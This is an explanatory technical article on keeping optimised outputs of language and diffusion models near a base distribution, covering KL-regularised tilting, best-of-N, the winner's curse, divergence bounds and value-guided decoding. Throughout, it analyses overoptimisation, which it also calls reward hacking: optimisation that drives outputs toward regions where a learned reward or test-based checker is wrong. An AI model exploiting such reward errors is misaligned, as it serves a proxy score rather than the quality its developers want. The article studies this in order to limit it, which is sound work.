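# Keeping optimised outputs near a base distribution: KL-regularised sampling, classifier-free guidance and best-of-N selection

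## Why optimised outputs drift to where a learned reward is unreliable

Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots and the diffusion models behind image generators, sample each output from a probability distribution. A typical sample is often not good enough when the user wants a correct proof, a helpful answer or a picture that matches its caption. Developers therefore train a second model to score outputs, and then favour the outputs with high scores. This works up to a point, but favouring high scores also shifts the outputs away from the kind the scoring model learned from, and its scores for these new outputs can be unreliable.

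Several techniques limit how far outputs move from the base distribution during generation, without retraining the model. One family reweights the base distribution by the score and penalises departures from it. Best-of-N selection draws a fixed number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Other methods cap how much more likely any output may become, or lower the scores of candidates that look unfamiliar. Classifier-free guidance, common in image generation, doesn't use a score. It amplifies the prompt's effect on the model's predictions, and increasing the guidance also moves samples away from the base distribution.

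### The base model and its reward model

The unoptimised model is the base model, and its outputs follow the base distribution, written $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a chatbot it is usually a language model that developers have already tuned to imitate example answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual route from there to a score. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt from the base model and ask a person which is better. From many such comparisons they fit a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and an answer to a number. The fit assumes the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference in reward:

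$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The learned reward model's score is the proxy reward, an estimate of the true reward, which is the quality the developer actually wants. As a stand-in for the true reward, experimenters use either problems with known answers or a larger "gold" reward model that replaces the human judges. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a numerical true reward exists where people supply only comparisons. They prefer to measure the win rate, which is how often a method's output beats an output of a comparison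 model, usually the base model.

Overoptimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured how it develops using gold reward models. It can occur without any training of the base model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as a reward model chose among more and more candidates.

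### Errors where the base model seldom goes

Distribution shift is part of the explanation. Suppose longer answers were usually better among the pairs that people compared. A reward model that relies on length will then predict their choices well, but it will badly misjudge answers from a model that has learned to pad them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists length, style, format and loopholes among the things that optimisation can find and that were rare in the comparison data.

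Ackermann and colleagues reproduced the effect in a two-dimensional problem. Each answer is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the base distribution is a round cloud of points at the centre. Their reward model had one hidden layer of four units. They measured its accuracy by taking pairs of points from the current, partly optimised distribution and counting how often the model ranked them as the true reward does. Accuracy was high at the start but dropped quickly once the distribution moved, and the true reward improved for a while and then got worse. They then refitted the same network to the same comparisons, giving more weight to those that resembled the current distribution's outputs. Accuracy near the current distribution recovered, and three rounds of this came close to the optimum.

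More data would not have fixed the original reward model, because a network that cannot represent the whole reward surface must be wrong somewhere. Fitting it to the base model's outputs leaves the errors where those outputs are rare. Ackermann and colleagues prove a more general result, that even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model that best fits the base model's outputs is in general not the one that best fits the optimised model's outputs.

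Their results with real language models support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret, so the toy problem is better evidence for the mechanism. On a summarisation task with Pythia 1B, a small open model, their method raised the win rate over reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a gold reward model as the judge. But the method also moves the anchor of the drift penalty from the base model to the latest model. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain from the full method, which reached 71.7%. The weights also hardly vary in these runs, because they are raised to the power 0.001, which shrinks even a weight of $e^{50}$ to 1.05.

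Tests across datasets have a similar weakness. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports reward models whose gains on familiar preference data do not carry over to other preference datasets. But the datasets differ in their prompts, response lengths, response sources and labelling rules all at once, so we cannot tell how much of the failure comes from unfamiliar responses.

A learned reward does not always become unreliable when the outputs move away from the base distribution. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B with a judge whose scores are meant to be calibrated probabilities of correctness, and checks those scores against the answer key on all 25,600 samples of each run. As the model's answers changed during training, the gap between the judge's probabilities and the observed accuracy averaged 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a softmax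 judge built on the same network. The average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. Correctness is probably easier to judge reliably on questions with an answer key than helpfulness or style are, but the result is a reason not to treat distance from the base as error.

### The winner's curse

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate tends to favour overestimates, even if the reward model's errors are equally common everywhere. The top candidate usually wins partly because it is good and partly because its score is too high. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which every bidder estimates an item's value and the winning estimate, which is the highest, is likely to be too high. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to candidate answers in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Management researchers call the same effect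 the optimizer's curse, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as an instance of regression to the mean.

The size of the overestimate has a simple formula when true values and errors are independent and follow normal distributions, with errors that average zero. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from true values, and $\kappa_N$ the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives, for the candidate with the highest score,

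$$\text{expected overestimate} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N, \qquad \text{expected true gain over the average} = h^2\,\sigma\,\kappa_N .$$

If σ = 1 and half the variance is error, the winner among 10 candidates scores 1.54 above the average ($\kappa_N$ = 1.54), but its true value is only 0.77 above. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 3.24 and 1.62.

The overestimate therefore doubles, but so does the true gain. With well-behaved noise, the winner's true reward falls short of its estimate but is never worse than that of a winner chosen from fewer candidates. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws the same distinction for randomised experiments. A decision maker who wants to minimise regret cares about the true outcome of the chosen option, so an inflated estimate does no harm if that option was still the right one.

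The true reward falls only if a very high score becomes evidence of a mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs such a case without any noise. The true outcome is a piecewise-linear function of a treatment between 0 and 1, and it peaks inside the interval. The fitted model is accurate on historical data, but its optimum is at treatment 1, where the true outcome is zero. If the true peak is at 0.9, the model predicts that treatment 1 will achieve 95% of the best attainable outcome.

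### Density ratio, KL divergence and χ² divergence

Any method that limits drift needs a way to measure it. The basic quantity belongs to a single output $y$. Its density ratio $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the optimised distribution π divided by its probability under the base. Consider a model with only three possible outputs, and suppose that the reward model's errors on them are known:

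| Output | Base probability | Optimised probability | Density ratio | Size of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio under the optimised distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\log w(y) = 0.2\log 0.4 + 0.4\log 1 + 0.4\log 4 = 0.371$$

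The χ² divergence is the average, under the base distribution, of the squared distance of the ratio from 1:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,(w(y)-1)^2 = 0.5(0.36) + 0.4(0) + 0.1(9) = 1.08$$

Both are zero when the two distributions coincide. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) define the χ² divergence with a factor of ½ in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, but Sriraman and Block do not. Without that factor, 1 + χ² is the average density ratio under the optimised distribution, which is 2.08 here.

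The largest density ratio, M, is 4 in the example. Since 1 + χ² is an average of the density ratio, it is at most M. *Two-Moment Inequalities for Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information* (2017) gives the bound that KL is at most log(1 + χ²). In the example, KL is 0.371, log(1 + χ²) is 0.732 and log M is 1.386. Capping the largest ratio therefore limits both divergences, but KL can be modest even when the ratio is enormous for an output that remains uncommon after optimisation.

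### Two inequalities that turn closeness into accuracy

Let Δ(y) be the absolute difference between proxy and true reward on output $y$. Developers can hope to keep its average small under the base distribution, because that is where the comparisons came from. They need it small under π. Writing π as the base distribution times the density ratio connects the two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,w(y)\,\Delta(y)$$

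If no ratio exceeds M, replacing every $w(y)$ by M can only enlarge the sum. This gives the **ratio bound**:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] \le M\cdot \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\Delta]$$

In the three-output example, the average error is 0.14 under the base distribution and 0.26 after optimisation, which is below the bound of 4 × 0.14 = 0.56.

The other inequality applies Cauchy-Schwarz, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of $w$ under the base is 1 + χ², and the **χ² bound** follows:

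$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] \le \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\cdot \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\Delta^2]}$$

The mean squared error under the base is 0.034, so the bound is the square root of 2.08 × 0.034, or 0.266, just above the actual value of 0.26. The bound is this tight because the errors in the table grow roughly in proportion to the density ratios. Huang and colleagues build their analysis of sampling methods on this inequality, and *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) lists it with related inequalities for other divergences.

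The corresponding bound for KL divergence is weaker. It limits the average error to the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^{\Delta}$ under the base, and the exponential lets a few large errors dominate the bound. The difference is clearest for outputs that are very rare under the base. By the ratio bound, the probability of a set of such outputs can grow at most M-fold. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) uses Cauchy-Schwarz to show that it can reach at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times the square root of its base probability. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one in a million base outputs. With the three-output example's figures as limits, a largest ratio of 4 keeps these outputs to at most 0.0004% of the total, and a χ² divergence of 1.08 keeps them below 0.15%. A KL divergence of 0.371 lets them reach almost 4%.

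The bounds also differ in how accurate the reward model must be. The ratio bound needs only a small average error on base outputs, while the χ² bound needs a small average *squared* error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Sriraman and Block think squared error is the wrong measure for a model trained on comparisons, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which candidate comes top. They instead measure how often the proxy and true reward rank two base outputs differently, and use the ratio bound to bound how often this happens under the optimised distribution.

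Both bounds also assume that the reward model's accuracy on this base model's outputs is known. When other people trained the reward model on other models' answers, that accuracy is a guess. Neither bound helps find better outputs. The base distribution's coverage is how much probability it gives to the outputs that a better policy would produce. Where coverage is poor, a policy kept close to the base will produce mediocre outputs.

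### A constructed example

One artificial case is simple enough to work through by hand for nearly every method. Under the base distribution, the proxy reward $u$ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The true reward equals $u$ for every output with $u$ up to 0.99, and it is 0 for every output above that. The base model's average true reward is

$$\int_0^{0.99} u\,du = 0.490$$

against an average proxy reward of 0.5.

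This reward model is very accurate by ordinary standards. It is exactly right on 99% of base outputs and orders about 98% of random pairs correctly, with an average error of 0.00995 and a mean squared error of 0.0099. If a developer samples only from the upper half of the scores, every density ratio is 2 or 0. The average proxy reward is then 0.75 and the average true reward is 0.730, so the true reward improves substantially and the proxy overestimates it only slightly. Sampling only from the top 1% raises the maximum density ratio to 100 and the χ² divergence to 99. The average proxy reward rises to 0.995, but the average true reward falls to zero.

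The ratio bound equals the actual error in both cases, which is 2 × 0.00995 = 0.0199 for the upper half and 100 × 0.00995 = 0.995 for the top 1%. The χ² bound is 0.141 for the upper half, about seven times the actual error, and matches the actual error to three decimal places for the top 1%.

Assuming uniform scores is less restrictive than it looks, because any score can be replaced by its rank, meaning the share of base outputs that score lower. Khalaf and colleagues make the same assumption for this reason. The replacement doesn't affect methods that use only the order of the scores, such as best-of-N. It does change how methods that weight outputs by the size of their scores behave, so the example's numbers for those methods hold only if the scores were uniform to begin with. The cliff at 0.99 is invented. Placing every error exactly where optimisation leads is a pessimistic assumption,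 while placing none anywhere else is an optimistic one.

### Where restraint can act

A developer can try to keep optimised outputs away from regions where the learned reward is unreliable by changing the target distribution, how candidates are chosen, or how each candidate is scored.

One way to restrain optimisation is to choose a target distribution for the outputs, such as the one with the highest proxy reward after a penalty on KL or χ² divergence from the base distribution, and then find a way to sample from it. If the target's density ratio to the base never exceeds 2, the bad outputs in the example, which make up the top 1% of base outputs by score, can be at most 2% of the target's outputs, however high their scores.

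A developer can limit how strongly high scores affect the choice of output, without explicitly specifying a target distribution, by drawing only a few candidates or by choosing among them at random with a preference for high scores. Ten draws from the base model include one of the bad outputs less than 10% of the time. This approach overlaps with specifying a target distribution, because returning one of N draws cannot make any output more than N times as likely as it was under the base model.

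Restraint on the score means deducting from the score of each suspicious candidate before comparing them. In the example, taking 1 off every output above 0.99 would remove the trap without doing any harm, but it would require a way to identify those outputs other than by their score. Yu and colleagues argue for this kind of restraint because a limit on the whole distribution holds back every unusual output, including those that are unusually good. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features, and the worse its prediction for a candidate, the larger the deduction. This measures how unfamiliar an answer is rather than whether its score is wrong, so it misses familiar answers that the reward model overrates and penalises unfamiliar answers that are good.

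## KL-regularised sampling: reweighting the base distribution by reward

A developer who wants high scores without much drift can put both aims into one objective: the average proxy reward, minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base distribution. For a fixed prompt, the developer looks for the distribution π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

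where $r$ is the proxy reward and β is the price, in reward, of one unit of KL. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences, pursues this objective by changing the model's weights. But the objective has an exact solution that doesn't mention weights at all, and several methods try to sample from that solution while leaving the base model as it is.

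### Deriving the exponential tilt

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward and the penalty fit into a single logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

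Putting $Z\pi^*(y)$ in place of the denominator gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the unique optimum is $\pi^*$, the exponential tilt of the base distribution. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) gives this proof for image-like outputs, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives it for an AI agent's full sequence of actions. The same proof works in both cases because it does not depend on the type of output.

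The optimised distribution in the previous section's three-output example is a tilt of the base distribution. Let outputs A, B and C have rewards 0, 0.92 and 2.30, and let β = 1. The factors $e^{r}$ are then 1, 2.5 and 10. Multiplying them by the base probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives 0.5, 1 and 1, which add up to $Z$ = 2.5. Dividing by 2.5 gives the optimised probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The average reward is 1.29 and the KL divergence is 0.37, so the objective is 0.92, which is log 2.5.

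The last equation also shows that any other distribution falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilt. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use this identity to treat the optimisation as a sampling problem, since a method does better on the objective the smaller the KL divergence of its output distribution from the tilt.

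### What the penalty weight does

When β is very large, every factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to 1, so the tilted distribution is almost the same as the base distribution. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward, divided among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

Between these limits, the tilt multiplies the odds of output $a$ against output $b$ by $e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$. A reward lead of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) makes this relationship explicit by writing the tilt as the base distribution multiplied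 by the 1/β power of a "human preference distribution", which is proportional to $e^{r}$.

An output with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after the tilt, whatever its reward, because the tilt multiplies the base probability by a finite factor. The KL penalty also rules it out, since any distribution that gives such an output positive probability has infinite KL divergence from the base model. But language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the base model produces an output once in a trillion samples. Its reward must exceed that of the other outputs by 27.6β for it to become about as likely as all of them combined. That lead is 27.6 at β = 1 but only 1.4 at β = 0.05.

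Exponential reweighting can make rare reward-model errors common in the output. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a score of 1 to one in a million outputs from the base distribution and 0 to everything else. At β = 0.095, the bad outputs make up 3.6% of the reweighted distribution. At β = 0.05, they make up 99.8%. The KL penalty sets no fixed limit on the ratio of an output's new probability to its base probability. Heavy-tailed reward errors, where huge overestimates are comparatively common, make this problem much worse.

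### Reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for the tilt as Bayes' rule. The base distribution is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and the tilt is the posterior.

This reading is literal when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. If $r(y)$ is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the tilted distribution is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Take two texts whose probabilities of being inoffensive are 0.9 and 0.3. The ratio of the first text's probability to the second's is three times what it was under the base model. At β = 0.5 it is nine times as large, as it would be if two independent judges had each reported the same probabilities. So 1/β is in effect the number of times the calculation counts the same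 evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a weak one treats the observation almost as absolute truth.

The same Bayesian terms describe overoptimisation. A learned reward is one fallible piece of evidence, and a low β counts it many times, as though each repetition were new. Bayes' rule does not protect against this, because it assumes the likelihood is correct.

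Korbak and colleagues give a further reason for the penalty, which holds even when the reward is perfect. Without a penalty, the best policy is to produce the single highest-scoring output every time. They call this distribution collapse and list studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made the outputs less fluent and less varied. They argue that the penalty keeps the model generating varied text. They also point to training methods that achieve comparable results by minimising a different divergence from a target distribution, without maximising reward. In their view, the benefit comes from closeness to the target, and reinforcement learning is only one way to achieve it.

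Proponents of the Bayesian view acknowledge that it does not explain why the average reward in some RLHF runs grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help in choosing β. The view is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. A wrong reward can make the target wrong, and even when the target is good, the sampler may fail to match it. The target also does not have to come from a numerical reward. For example, a developer who wants a dialogue system never to swear can set the likelihood to 0 for texts with swear words and to 1 for all others, which leaves the relative probabilities of the acceptable texts unchanged.

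### The constructed example under the tilt

In the constructed example, with its uniform proxy reward $u$ and its worthless outputs above 0.99, the tilt has density proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, and the integrals have exact answers:

| β | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Share of bad outputs | Largest density ratio | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.566 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 0.04 |
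| 0.2 | 0.807 | 0.758 | 4.9% | 5.0 | 0.65 |
| 0.095 | 0.905 | 0.806 | 10.0% | 10.5 | 1.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.770 | 18.1% | 20 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.361 | 63.2% | 100 | 3.61 |

The average true reward starts at 0.490 for the base distribution, peaks at 0.806 and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. For β below about 0.1, a short formula is accurate enough to locate the peak:

$$\text{average true reward} \approx (0.99-\beta)\,e^{-0.01/\beta}$$

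The exponential is the share of outputs that avoid the bad region, and 0.99 − β is the average quality of those outputs. Lowering β raises the average quality but reduces the share. Setting the derivative of their product to zero gives β² + 0.01β − 0.0099 = 0, so β = 0.0946.

At the best value of β, 10% of outputs are worthless, compared with 1% under the base distribution. The tilt produces more of these outputs but improves others, and finding the best balance requires some knowledge of the true reward. Setting β too high does less harm than setting it too low. At β = 0.2, about twice the best value, true reward is 0.05 below its peak, but at β = 0.01 the tilted distribution is worse than the base distribution, so a sampler that failed and returned base outputs would do better than an exact one.

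Density ratios can be far larger when the scores are not uniform. With the one-in-a-million error described earlier, the ratio at β = 0.095 is about 36,000, because hardly any other outputs have high scores and share the added probability.

### Why a language model cannot sample the tilt directly

A language model generates one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. For each partial output, it gives the base probability of every possible next token. Sampling from the tilted distribution in the same way requires that distribution's next-token probabilities, which depend on rewards that the reward model can assign only to finished outputs.

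Write $y_{\le t}$ for the first $t$ tokens and define the value of a partial output as the average factor that it will earn if the base model finishes it:

$$V(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,y_{\le t}\right]$$

The tilt's next-token probabilities are then

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

Each token gains or loses probability according to how it changes the likely reward of the whole output. The formula is exact, but $V$ is a sum over all possible continuations, and Khalaf and colleagues note that their number grows exponentially with the remaining length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are about $10^{470}$ continuations.

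Rejection sampling avoids $V$. The developer draws a complete output from the base model and accepts it with probability $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If the output is rejected, the developer draws again. The accepted outputs follow the tilt exactly. If some output attains $r_{\max}$, the average number of draws equals the largest density ratio, which is about 10.6 at the best β in the constructed example. For long outputs, the number can be impractically large. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that a tilt that at most doubles the probability of any next token can still multiply the probability of a whole output by $2^{H}$, where $H$ is the number of tokens. A 100-token output could therefore take about $10^{30}$ draws on average.

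Practical methods therefore approximate the tilt. Korbak and colleagues group them under the two main approaches to Bayesian computation. Reinforcement learning fits a model to the posterior, and decoding methods change how the base model generates so that its outputs resemble samples from the posterior.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In RLHF the trainer samples outputs from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The penalty is easy to include, because the log density ratio of a complete output is a sum over its tokens:

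$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

The trainer can subtract β times the log ratio at each token and add the reward model's score after the last one. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) also works at the token level. At each step, the improved policy is the next-token distribution that maximises expected value minus a KL penalty. This is again an exponential tilt, but of a single token's distribution.

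Trainers cannot compute the KL divergence over all outputs, so they estimate it from samples. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) averages log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over outputs sampled from the optimised model. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and the value for a single sample can be negative. In the three-output example, the values are −0.92 for output A, 0 for B and 1.39 for C. Another estimator averages ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). It has the same mean when the two distributions allow the same outputs, because ρ then averages 1 under π, and it is never negative. In the example, its values are 0.58, 0 and 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.89 for the first estimator.

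An unbiased estimate of the KL penalty can still give the wrong gradient. Differentiating ρ − 1 − log ρ with the sampled outputs held fixed gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). This reversed KL penalises the model for no longer producing outputs that the base model produces, whereas the original penalises it for producing outputs that are rare under the base model.

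A trained network only approximates the tilted distribution, because the network may be unable to represent it or training may stop before reaching it. *$Q\sharp$* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second problem. A model sees a graph in which $d$ paths leave a central node, and must write out the path to a given goal. Ordinary training teaches it to choose the first step at random, so it is right one time in $d$. For small β, sampling from the tilted distribution would nearly always give the right path. Yet training with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, left accuracy at one in $d$ or lower. Guiding the same model with a learned value function raised accuracy to close to 100%.

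The objective also penalises lost variety only slightly. Suppose the tilt divides its probability equally between two kinds of good answer and the trained model produces only one of them. The model's KL divergence from the tilt is then log 2, which at β = 0.1 lowers the objective by only 0.07 in units of reward. For this reason, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, recommend measuring the divergence in both directions. The tilt's KL divergence from the model is infinite if the model never produces one of the two kinds, and large if it produces one very rarely.

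### The penalty in the training of reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues call the KL penalty critical because it limits reward hacking and catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had. In 2025, developers of reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, disagreed on whether to keep the penalty. Much of their training uses verifiable rewards, which come from a rule that checks the final answer or runs tests on the code.

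Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dropped the KL penalty. They reasoned that the penalty is meant to keep outputs where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule for checking answers is not limited in this way. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped it because training a model to reason at length moves it far from its starting point anyway.

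Other papers kept the KL penalty in some form. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes it alongside rule-based rewards. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, kept it to stabilise long training runs and preserve variety, but regularly replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by domain and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

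In principle, a weak KL penalty barely offsets the reward for correct answers, even on hard questions. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the base model's answers to a question are correct, and correct answers earn a reward of 1. A model that produces only the correct answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the base model. If $p$ is 1%, the divergence is 4.6, so at β = 0.001 the penalty is less than 0.005.

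Real training does not follow this efficient route. A model that learns to check its work or explore several approaches changes its style at every step. If each token adds 0.01 to the KL divergence, a 10,000-token answer reaches 100, and the same weak penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward. This supports the practical objection in *DAPO*, but it gives no reason to think that distance from the base is harmless.

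When rewards are verifiable, a KL penalty is much less necessary as a guard against reward error, but it still helps preserve variety. Without the penalty, every distribution over correct answers is equally good, even one that always returns the same solution, whereas the optimum with the penalty keeps the base model's mixture of correct solutions. A checking rule can still be wrong, for instance when a program passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

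Other methods can limit drift from the base model without a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, also keeps each updated model close to the previous one. This slows drift but doesn't cap it, because many small updates can add up to a large change. Developers can also stop training at a chosen KL divergence, which often has much the same effect as an explicit penalty.

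### Guiding each token with a learned value function

In controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues leave the base model unchanged and train a second network, called a prefix scorer, to estimate how well a partial output will turn out. In the simplest training procedure, the base model generates complete responses, the reward model scores each one, and the prefix scorer learns to predict that score from every partial version of the response. A second procedure trains the prefix scorer to match its estimate for a partial output to the average of its own estimates one token later, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the response. With this procedure, the prefix scorer can therefore learn from responses that other models generated.

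During generation, the sampler adds the scorer's estimate, divided by β, to the base model's log probability for each candidate token, then samples from the resulting distribution. Lowering β strengthens the guidance without retraining. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering (2026)* saves computation by scoring only the $k$ tokens that the base model considers most likely, so the sampler cannot choose any other token, even one the scorer would rate highly.

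The scorer estimates the average *reward* of the continuations, while the tilt requires the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Mudgal and colleagues derive their rule as the exact solution of an objective that applies the trade-off separately at each token, which they note is more restrictive than the objective for whole outputs. The two rules can favour opposite choices. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, the left branch of a tree always leads to a reward of 0.1, while the right branch leads to a reward of 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. The right branch's average reward is only 0.05, so controlled decoding favours the left branch at every β. If the base model chooses each branch half the time and β = 0.1, the tilt takes the right branch 99.8% of the time, because that branch's weight, $0.05\,e^{10}+0.95$, is far larger than the left branch's, $e^{1}$.

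The right branch is correct for the stated objective, but whether it is a wise choice depends on the reward model. The exact value depends heavily on rare, very high scores, which are the most likely to be errors. If the 5% of outputs that appear successful are overrated, the less faithful method is safer.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, $Q\sharp$, estimates the exact value. When an answer is simply right or wrong, their network needs to predict only the probability $p$ that the base model will finish correctly from a given point, and the value is

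$$V = 1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}$$

One network then works for every β. The formula also suggests why controlled decoding drifts so far from the base distribution. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a token that leads to success 90% of the time, relative to one that leads to success 10% of the time, by about nine. Controlled decoding multiplies the same odds by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000.

Their tests on mathematics problems used a value network with 1 billion parameters to guide Llama models with 8 billion:

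| Base model and test | Base accuracy | Controlled decoding | $Q\sharp$ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, $Q\sharp$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The accuracy advantage over controlled decoding was small, between 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points, but the KL divergence was at most half as large. Controlled decoding was also more sensitive to β, and with strong guidance its accuracy fell below the base model's. These experiments train on correctness itself, so they show how much accuracy each method gains for a given drift from the base model, but provide little evidence about what happens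 when the reward is wrong.

A value network, like a reward model, is reliable mainly on inputs similar to its training data. If it is trained only on partial outputs from the base model, guidance can lead generation to partial outputs where its estimates are poor. $Q\sharp$ therefore has the guided model write the beginning of each training example and the base model finish it. A second round of this raised validation accuracy by about one percentage point on each of the two tests.

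Small errors in the value network can also build up along an output. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, which the base model produces with equal probability. The target allows only sequences without *c*, so *a* and *b* should each appear half the time. If the value network overestimates every partial output ending in *a* by 10%, the sampler chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. In a sequence of 10,000 tokens, *a* then appears about 5,240 times on average instead of 5,000. This is almost five standard deviations too many, so nearly every sequence would look atypical under the correct distribution.

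In another of their examples, the value estimate arrives one token late. It therefore can't help choose the next token, and the guided sampler reproduces the base distribution. But the late estimate shows whether the previous token was a good choice, and a sampler that can go back could use that information.

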